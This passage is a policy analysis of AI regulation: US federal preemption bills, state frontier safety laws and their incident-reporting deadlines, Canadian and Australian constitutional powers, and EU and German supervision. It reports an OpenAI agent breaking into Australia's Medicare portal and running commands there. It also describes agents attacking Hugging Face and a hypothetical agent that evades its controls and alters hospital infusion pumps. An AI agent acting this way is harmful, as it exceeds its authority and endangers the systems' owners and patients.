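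EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement cannot preempt state law, since it only announces how the agency reads the statute it enforces. But a court could adopt the same reading, so EPIC's reply does not refute the preemption theory. Even if a court did, the theory would be little help against a frontier audit rule, because an audit does not require a model to change its answers.

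### Three versions of a federal clause

Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that state laws on use or deployment would remain in force. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* adds that the draft would also leave in place generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, such as negligence claims. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

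American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* observes that development and deployment are hard to separate. If a state forbids banks to use a model that reveals customers' account details, the rule is about use, but the developer may have to retrain the model before any bank can buy it. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the three-year freeze in court to get state laws struck down.

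The sponsors narrowed the clause over seven weeks of discussions, according to Capitol Releases. The resulting section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas, all connected with catastrophic harm: disclosure of risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, among the laws that the June draft would preempt. AB 2013 would probably survive section 9(b), because it is not about catastrophic risk.

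The July clause, however, has no end date. Doug Fiefia's complaint at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" was about the time limit in the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stronger AI safeguards, objected that the newer bill would be "permanently tying the hands of states" (ARI).

Section 9(b) may also reach further than the rest of the bill. The bill's duties apply only to companies that train models above 10^26 operations, but for preemption it counts anyone who builds or owns an AI model as a developer. The disclosure and audit categories probably cover only frontier models, because they refer to "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. The incident category has no such limit, so a state might be unable to require a smaller developer to report a dangerous loss of control, even though the federal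 law does not require it either. Congress could close this gap by limiting Section 9(b) to developers that have a federal duty on the same subject.

The clause does not clearly cover the decision to release a model. A state could not demand an outside certificate before release, because the audit category includes certificates and approvals. But a flat ban on releasing models with a specified dangerous capability fits none of the three categories. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Federal officials could suspend a model only under that section, but it does not mention states. A developer would still argue that a state ban obstructs the federal scheme, and might well win.

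On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a third version, which would turn the clause into a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in force.

### What happens to a stricter audit rule

Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 requiring a state-assigned auditor to check, every six months, how each developer of a model above 10^26 operations tests for catastrophic risks. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor of their choice once a year. The following is what would happen to the state rule if each version became law first.

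| Federal law in force | Does the state audit rule survive? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier statute, as in December 2026 | Yes | A court could strike it down on other constitutional grounds |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Probably not for three years | Whether an audit of a model already on sale regulates its development |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b), July 2026 | No | None for this rule; the position of older state laws is less clear |
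| Trahan's floor version, November 2026 | Probably | How a court would decide that a state law is more protective |

Section 9(b) is unclear about older laws because the bill does not define the word "new". If it means new since the federal act passed, Illinois's existing audit requirement would survive. If it means additional to the federal duties, the requirement would survive only where it does not exceed them. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, which supports the second reading. But a court would start from the text, so the sponsors would do better to define the word.

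The floor version has a different problem, because state and federal audits can each be stricter in some respects. The state rule above requires more frequent audits and doesn't let developers choose their auditor. But the July text would also place the largest developers under ongoing assessment by a licensed body, which could be more thorough than two visits a year. Someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. Comparing provisions is easier for courts and keeps more state law, but developers would have to follow the stricter provisions of both laws.

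Section 9(b) would still let states govern their own procurement, so a state could refuse to buy from developers that do not supply an audit report every six months. This would work better the more a developer wants the contract. A state drafting an audit law now could put the same requirement in its purchasing rules, in case a federal ceiling later blocks the law.

### The argument over one national rule

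Industry's argument for preemption is mainly about cost. In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reports. The estimate depends mostly on how much state laws slow adoption. If the effect were half as large as he assumed, and tax revenue fell in proportion, the saving would be about $320 billion, and with no effect it would be about $39 billion. CCIA used its own assumptions, and it represents companies that would benefit from preemption.

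The figure is also a poor guide to frontier laws, because Wagener estimated the effect of state AI laws in general. A bakery deciding whether to use a chatbot is unlikely to be put off by an audit duty on the company that trained the model. Schruers, CCIA's president, argued at the December panel that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith). This is a better argument for harmonising consumer product rules than for removing state duties that apply to a few very large developers. A useful estimate for frontier models would add up the cost of duplicate audits and reports, then subtract the value of catching any hazards that the extra checks find.

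A stronger argument for uniformity, which does not depend on the $600 billion figure, is that several auditors asking similar questions in different formats would take up the time of the same few safety staff. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the FRONTIER Act as a source of clear, uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). But federal minimum standards, with common formats for audits and reports, could remove much of this duplication and still let states ask for more.

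State attorneys general have objected mainly to losing state laws before Congress has replaced them. Forty of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress against the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and thirty-six opposed its revival that November. They pointed to state laws on deepfakes, deceptive robocalls and other harms to consumers, about which they often receive the first complaints. This objection is weaker against section 9(b), which would leave most such laws in place. It still applies to evidence about frontier models, because an attorney general whose state's reporting law was preempted would depend on reports from the federal scheme.

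Alan Butler, the president of EPIC, argues that the US president has no power to "eliminate" state laws, and the cases above support him. He would accept a national standard from Congress if it matched the strongest state protections, with ordinary conflict preemption to settle direct contradictions. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Some conservatives also dislike preemption. Chip Roy, a Republican representative from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

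The critics of a permanent ceiling have the better case. Audit methods are new, and a mistake in the federal rule would apply everywhere until Congress corrected it. A floor would cost developers more, but it would let a state respond to a hazard that the federal law did not cover.

### The position before the new Congress

None of the three versions was law at the beginning of December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the parts of the AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, Trahan promised to release the full text of her new version (Targeted News Service), but she had not done so ten days later. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without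 him. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

Any bill that does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses with the old Congress and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a floor bill on their own in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

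State frontier laws will probably remain in force during that time unless a court blocks them, and more states may pass their own. Democrats also gained six governorships and the attorney general's offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. States planning audits for 2027 should expect no federal clause at first but prepare for a federal floor, which now looks more likely than a ceiling.

### Powers that Canada could use

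Canada's Constitution Act, 1867 lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament and the provinces may each legislate, and AI is on neither list. Provinces control "property and civil rights", which covers contracts, most consumer protection and the licensing of professions, so they can regulate most everyday uses of AI. Parliament would have to base a law on frontier AI on one of its powers, and three look plausible.

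The criminal law power lets Parliament prohibit dangerous conduct and attach penalties. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada narrowly relied on this power to uphold a federal law that stops companies from requiring genetic tests. Parliament could similarly make it an offence to release a model that gives serious help with biological weapons. The power suits prohibitions better than detailed licensing schemes.

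Parliament also has power over trade and commerce. In 2011 the Court rejected a plan for a single national securities regulator because it took over too much day-to-day regulation from the provinces. In 2018 it accepted a cooperative plan whose federal part covered only risks to the whole financial system. A frontier law limited to severe national risks would resemble the second plan, while one covering every business use of AI would be closer to the first. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, relied on Parliament's power over trade between provinces and with other countries.

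The third basis is Parliament's power to legislate for "peace, order and good government" on matters of national concern. The Court used it in 2021 to uphold minimum national standards for carbon pricing, partly because one province's failure to act could seriously harm the others. This power would probably support frontier testing, since a dangerous model released from one province could also seriously harm the others. It probably would not support a general AI code, which would also cover software that poses no such risk, such as a hospital's scheduling system.

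When valid federal and provincial laws conflict, the federal law prevails, but Canadian courts define conflict narrowly. In 2005 the Supreme Court let Saskatchewan ban tobacco displays that federal law allowed, since shopkeepers could obey both laws by removing the displays. For the same reason, a provincial rule requiring audits every six months would probably survive alongside a federal rule requiring them every year, unless it frustrated the purpose of the federal law. Either level could also give tasks to the other's agencies by agreement, such as a province authorising a federal body to carry out its audits.

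### Powers that Australia could use

The Australian Constitution lists the national parliament's powers and leaves most other subjects to the states. The list doesn't mention AI, but the power over trading, financial and foreign corporations would support much national regulation of it. The High Court read that power broadly in the 2006 *Work Choices* case, when it upheld a national system of workplace law. Almost every frontier developer is a corporation, so a national law could probably require them to submit models for testing and report incidents. The parliament could also use its powers over communications, defence and external affairs, the last of which lets it carry out treaties.

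The corporations power does not cover everyone who uses AI. State departments are generally outside it, as are many partnerships and individuals. The states can fill such gaps by referring a subject to the national parliament, as they did for company law in 2001 after the High Court had struck down part of an earlier cooperative scheme. A referral would take longer to negotiate than an ordinary statute, so it suits a general AI code better than frontier testing.

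Under section 109 of Australia's Constitution, a valid national law overrides an inconsistent state law. Inconsistency has a broader meaning in Australia than in Canada, because it includes cases where the national law was meant to be the complete law on its subject. A stricter state audit rule could be invalid for that reason even if developers could obey both laws. The national parliament often avoids this result by stating in the act that state laws may operate alongside it.

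Australian courts also protect the states' ability to function as governments, a principle the High Court established in the *Melbourne Corporation* case of 1947. This principle is similar but not identical to the American rule against commandeering. A national law that made state health departments run frontier AI tests at their own expense would risk a court challenge, so an agreement with the states would be safer.

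## Fitting state safety laws and incident reports together

Until Congress passes a frontier AI law, three state laws are the main American rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but the reports go to different offices and have different deadlines.

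### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training. The bill places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

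Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, stating its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. It must also publish a framework that explains how it looks for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects the model's weights (its numerical parameters) from theft and responds to incidents. The laws require the developer to follow its own framework, so its promises are enforceable.

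Large developers also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries matter because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
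| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None stated for incident reports |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
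| Deadline if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

All frontier developers must report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large ones. A startup that trains a model above the threshold and earns $100 million a year would have to report an incident, but the attorney general could not seek these penalties if it failed to do so.

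California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from writing their own frontier safety rules. Many state politicians, however, want Congress to set only minimum standards, which would leave states free to adopt stricter ones.

### Which incidents count

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It means any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
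- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

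These definitions leave out most near misses. If a criminal gang steals a model's weights but nobody has been injured, the theft is not reportable. The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model were running out of control in a hospital's network and could kill someone within hours, the developer might have no duty under these laws to alert anyone. Most developers would presumably do so anyway, but the laws are partly intended to make the others report.

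The same event can still be reportable in one place and not in another:

- **Unconfirmed incidents.** New York and Illinois require a report once the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. California's deadline runs from "discovering" it, which a developer could read as confirming it. If the suspicion proves wrong after a week, two states will have a report and California may have none.
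- **Federal contracts.** SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. A confidentiality term in a defence contract could therefore block a report to California. New York's list of exceptions contains nothing similar, although federal secrecy law might still block the report there.
- **Universities.** New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models. If a private New York university released a frontier model nationally and lost control of it, California and Illinois could require a report that New York would not.
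- **Smaller models and other harms.** The European Union's lower compute threshold brings in models that all three state laws leave out. CSIS also found that the Union's idea of a severe risk includes infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm. A model that blacked out a city without injuring anyone, and caused $200 million of damage, would probably concern European regulators but fall below the American damage threshold.

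SB 53 has a second definition of an incident, which applies only to its whistleblower protections. It covers general-purpose models below the 10^26 threshold, as well as stolen weights that lead only to property damage. This broader definition extends protection to more staff, because the law protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents, but it does not make more incidents reportable.

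### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco sells a frontier model in all fifty states. At 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, one of its engineers reads logs showing that an internal agent evaded its controls over the weekend. The agent entered a hospital's network and changed the settings on several infusion pumps, which put one patient in intensive care. Other pumps are still at risk. The developer has lost control of a model and someone has been injured, so all three laws apply. The logs are clear enough that every deadline runs from 9:00.

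| Deadline (Pacific time) | Time since discovery | What is due | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9:00 | 24 hours | Emergency disclosure under all three laws | An appropriate authority, such as the police where the hospital is |
| Thursday 4 March, 9:00 | 72 hours | New York report | The office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 4 March, 9:00 | 72 hours | Illinois report | The Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general |
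| Tuesday 16 March, end of day | 15 days | California report | The Office of Emergency Services |

One call to the police on Monday could probably satisfy all three 24-hour rules, since each allows a report to any suitable authority with jurisdiction. But these laws don't require the police to tell the three state offices. California's office might not hear about the incident for another two weeks, even though the developer is based there. CAISI, the national evaluator, is not in the table because no federal frontier statute requires a report to it.

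The deadlines are harder to work out when the facts emerge slowly. Suppose the engineer sees only strange traffic on Monday, has enough evidence for a reasonable belief at 15:00 on Tuesday, and confirms the cause at 11:00 on Friday. The Illinois report would be due by 15:00 on Friday. New York's deadline would be the same if it runs from the reasonable belief, but 11:00 the following Monday if it runs from the determination. New York's act joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify which one governs. The state's new office can make rules, so it could resolve the ambiguity by choosing whichever moment comes first. California's deadline would be 20 March if "discovering" means confirming.

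These deadlines do not conflict. A developer can meet all of them by sending every report within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and it may correct the reports later. The 72 hours include weekends, so a developer that forms this belief on Friday evening must report by Monday evening. State offices will need someone on duty every weekend who can act on these reports.

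### The Medicare portal case

An Australian incident in 2026 tested how notification works without such deadlines. An OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

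The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Although Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported, the notification of the incident was much less satisfactory.

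| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
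| 19 September | By now, the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches the public | 97 |

The government first dated the breach 18 June, which fits these records because it was still 18 June in California. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* is the source for the report to the cyber security centre, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) is the source for the announcement. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long".

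OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. It began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to tell the government by 15 August. A 15-day deadline would have required it by 27 August, two weeks before the email. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because both deadlines start when the developer finds out. Reducing that delay would require better monitoring of agents while they work.

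Australia then added to the delay. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff found it about 35 hours later in a daily check. That is almost half of a 72-hour reporting period. The AI Safety Institute, which would have been well placed to judge the agent's behavior, learned of the incident nine days after the email. Governments could avoid much of this delay by giving every frontier developer a monitored emergency contact and deciding beforehand who will inform whom. New York and Illinois have partly done this by requiring each large developer to name three people whom officials can contact.

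The American state laws would probably not have required a report. SB 53 was in force when the breach happened, but nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and, according to the public record, the agent got around Medicare's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI. Even when an incident does qualify, the laws do not require the developer to notify the organisation whose system the agent entered. States could fix this by requiring developers to report any serious unauthorised entry by one of their agents to both the state and the victim. Many of these reports would concern minor breaches, so a short initial notice would usually be enough.

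The agent also visited the websites of two Australian state bodies, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Marles said these visits appeared normal and involved only public information. If the agent had broken in there too, an email to a federal agency would not by itself have warned either state.

### Copying another state's law

States can reduce the differences between their laws by copying one another, and Congress can later adopt the result as a national standard. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism." Lehane wants state laws to share three elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that extra provisions could lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws.

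When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in her memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise, in which California's wording replaced much of the bill but several of New York's own provisions survived. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

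Illinois followed on 6 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*). Its law used the same definitions and added a compulsory audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three states had created a de facto national compliance standard. But another legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called some of New York's provisions a "marked departure" from California's.

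The definitions shared by the three state laws save developers a great deal of work, because a legal team that has decided whether an incident qualifies in California has mostly decided the question for the other two states. The remaining differences are mostly additional requirements. They cost developers money, but none of them makes it impossible to obey all three laws.

Copying also spreads mistakes, such as the gap for near misses, which is now in three statutes and which each legislature would have to close separately. The laws may also diverge. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. If California replaced its 10^26 threshold and the other two states did not, some models would fall under only one law. The states could reduce this risk by reviewing their definitions together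 and changing them on the same date.

Khan points to a harder problem with the federal half of reverse federalism. Four years after Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Congress could copy the states' text for frontier models, but it would still need an agency to decide borderline cases.

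### Accepting a federal rule through an equivalence clause

An equivalence clause lets a developer satisfy a state's law by meeting another government's rule. SB 53 has one for incident reports, which works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. It has no duty to do so, and it cannot designate another state's law or a European one.
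2. The federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It does not have to send any reports to California.
3. The document's purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A general law on data breaches would not qualify.
4. The developer must declare to the Office that it intends to use the federal route.
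5. From then on, California treats the developer as complying to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Falling short of the standard violates SB 53, so the state attorney general can sue if the developer is a large one.
6. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions. The developer can also withdraw its declaration.

A voluntary federal standard could become binding in practice, because California can designate federal guidance as an alternative way to meet its incident reporting rules. If CAISI published suitable guidance, California designated it, and a large developer chose to comply this way, ignoring the guidance could cost the developer up to $1 million per violation. The developer would still have to publish its framework and model reports, because the alternative covers only incident reporting.

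New York's clause is nearly identical, but it also requires a developer using the federal route to send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. California should add the same requirement. Without it, the state could designate a good federal law and then stop receiving reports, unless the federal government chose to forward them.

Illinois's clause is more demanding because it can excuse a developer from the whole act, including its publication duties. The federal rule must address catastrophic risk in a way substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. If a federal rule meets every condition, Illinois's agency must designate it. The clause does not require developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

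A federal rule could therefore qualify in one state and fail in another. Suppose Congress required reports to CAISI within five days, kept a 24-hour emergency rule and used the states' definition of an incident. California could accept this, because five days is stricter than its own 15. New York and Illinois would have good reason to refuse, because five days is slower than 72 hours. A 72-hour federal rule could qualify in both California and New York, but Illinois would still require the audits. Congress could satisfy all three states by adopting the 72-hour deadline and an audit duty, provided it left state law in place. If it set a federal ceiling instead, the clauses would have little effect.

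None of the three clauses appears to have been used. The New York and Illinois clauses are not yet in force, and California has no obvious federal rule to designate. The 2022 cyber act is the closest law, but it concerns attacks on critical infrastructure rather than catastrophic risk from AI models.

### Sending one report to several governments

The states can reduce paperwork without waiting for Congress by accepting a common filing. In the hospital example, the developer had to send reports to four offices. If ten more states copied Illinois and each added two recipients, the developer would have to send reports to 24. A shared website could deliver one report to all of them.

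The states would have little to negotiate about the contents of a shared report, because all three laws provide for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Each state's office must establish a way to report, but it doesn't have to be separate from the others, so the offices could probably agree on a shared website without new legislation. Each state would keep its own deadline and its own power to investigate. The website would record when each report arrived, which would settle later arguments about whether it was on time.

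A common filing should also give each incident a single identification number. California's office must publish anonymised, combined figures on incidents every year from 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. If three states each report the hospital incident, a reader who adds up their figures will count three incidents. A shared number would let the states recognise duplicates and combine what each investigation had found.

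A shared reporting website is a better first step than relying on equivalence clauses, because it works with existing law and every participating state still receives the report. But it also creates a single target for hackers, who could learn which safeguards had failed and how. The website should therefore delete its copy once every office has confirmed receipt, and the states should keep a telephone line for emergencies. CAISI could also receive the reports, although sending them there would be voluntary for developers until a federal law required it.

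### Who else may see a report

An incident report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. All three states exempt these reports and the summaries of risk from internal use from their public records laws. The offices can still share some of this material with other governments, but their powers to do so differ.

California may send incident reports to its legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Officials must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. Both states can therefore send incident reports to CAISI. Neither law clearly permits sending them to New York, because "state agencies" most naturally means the state's own agencies.

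New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which appears to include both CAISI and other states. It may also share the summaries of risk from internal use. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois do not mention these summaries, and both states limit access to staff who need the information. California might therefore be unable to warn New York about a risky internal model, even though New York could warn California.

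Forwarding also makes it uncertain whether a report will stay confidential. New York exempts forwarded reports from its own records law, but it cannot change the recipient's law. SB 53 protects a report "submitted" to California's office under that act, so a copy from New York might not qualify. Illinois's exemption more broadly covers any incident report submitted to its agency or attorney general. A federal agency would have to rely on the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which include one for confidential business information. A common filing avoids much of this problem between states, because each office receives the report directly from the developer under its own law.

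States could sign an agreement covering the reports they still need to forward, which would name the receiving office, limit who may read the reports and require notice before any disclosure. California and Illinois would probably need to amend their laws first to name other states as permitted recipients. The agreement should also include CAISI and cover the information it sends back to states. A state can send CAISI an incident report today, but none of the three laws gives the state a right to learn whether CAISI tested the model afterwards or what it found.

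## How the European Union, Germany and its Länder divide AI supervision

European officials investigating a high-risk product that runs on a frontier model can ask the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the model, for information about it. American state officials lack this right. National authorities supervise most of these products, and in Germany the Länder do part of this work, including supervising their own schools, police forces and local councils. The Länder asked the federal government to take over much of this work, but it refused.

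### What the AI Act gives to each level

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is a product that people use, such as a tool that marks essays. One general-purpose model may run inside hundreds of systems.

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. Developers must give documentation to the companies that build on their models (Article 53). If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Office (Article 55). Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts (Articles 91 and 92), whereas CAISI relies on voluntary agreements for the same access. Since then the Office has also been able to tell a developer to restrict or withdraw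 a model (Article 93). A developer that refuses any of these demands risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European AI Board and a scientific panel support this work. The Board has one representative from each member state and encourages national authorities to apply the act in the same way (Articles 65 and 66). Germany has a single seat, so the sixteen Länder have no vote of their own. The panel's independent experts can alert the Office to a systemic risk (Articles 68 and 90). National authorities can also call on them, possibly for a fee (Article 69).

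Member states check that AI systems on sale or in use obey the law, a task called market surveillance (Articles 70 and 74). The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in the act's Annex III, including hiring, policing and education.

Article 75 links national authorities' supervision of AI systems with the AI Office's supervision of the models inside them. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. If the same company made both the model and the system, the Office can supervise the system too.

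The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, mainly delayed the duties on high-risk AI. These now start on 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models were already in force and remain so. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's role where one company makes both the model and the system, though national authorities keep some fields, such as law enforcement and finance. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), a committee report, describes two smaller changes. Machinery moves to a part of the AI Act that leaves most AI requirements to machinery law, and companies may test more kinds of high-risk systems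 in real conditions before selling them.

### How Germany divides the national share

Germany's implementing act, known as KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the Union's deadline. It covers AI systems but not the frontier models inside them. The Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which also regulates energy and telecommunications, supervises these systems by default under section 2 of the act (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), but most of that section sets out exceptions assigned to other authorities.

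| AI system | Supervisor | Paragraph of section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything without a special rule, such as a private employer's hiring software | Bundesnetzagentur | 1 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | The authority that already checks the product, usually a Land one | 2 |
| AI directly connected with regulated financial business, such as credit scoring | Usually BaFin, the federal financial supervisor | 3 and 4 |
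| High-risk systems for policing, border control, courts and elections, unless a Land body supplies or uses them | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | 5 |
| Any system that a Land or municipal body supplies or uses | An authority chosen under Land law | 6 |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | An authority chosen under Land law | 8 |

Paragraph 6 assigns supervision according to who uses a system. If the federal police and the Bavarian police use the same high-risk face-recognition program, the chamber supervises the federal police and a Bavarian authority supervises the Bavarian police.

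The chamber consists of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and two vice-presidents, who decide by majority and may not take instructions. Union law requires complete independence in these fields because the systems affect people's liberty and votes. The Left party argued that the agency's own leaders could not meet this standard, and the Länder asked for a further legal check. The federal government replied that the chamber complies. The ban on instructions protects individual decisions, but the same three people run an agency that answers to ministries in the rest of its work.

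The safeguard is weaker for tax offices. The Bundesnetzagentur may act against a federal tax authority only with the Finance Ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case and would then be supervising its own subordinates.

The Bundesnetzagentur coordinates the different authorities, forwarding complaints from the public and requests from the AI Office to the right one. Its new coordination and competence centre gives other authorities expert help with complex cases, offers training, recommends ways to test systems and works towards uniform answers to legal questions. It can also set up a federal-Länder committee on AI. The Bundestag committee expected this body to hold only non-binding discussions of real cases.

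### The Länder ask for central supervision

Unusually for a dispute over delegation, the Länder wanted less freedom than the federal government would give them. In an opinion of 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments, called for market surveillance to be centralised nationwide. The federal government published the opinion with its reply (Bundesregierung, 2026). Central supervision would also have saved the Länder money, but their arguments deserve attention on their merits.

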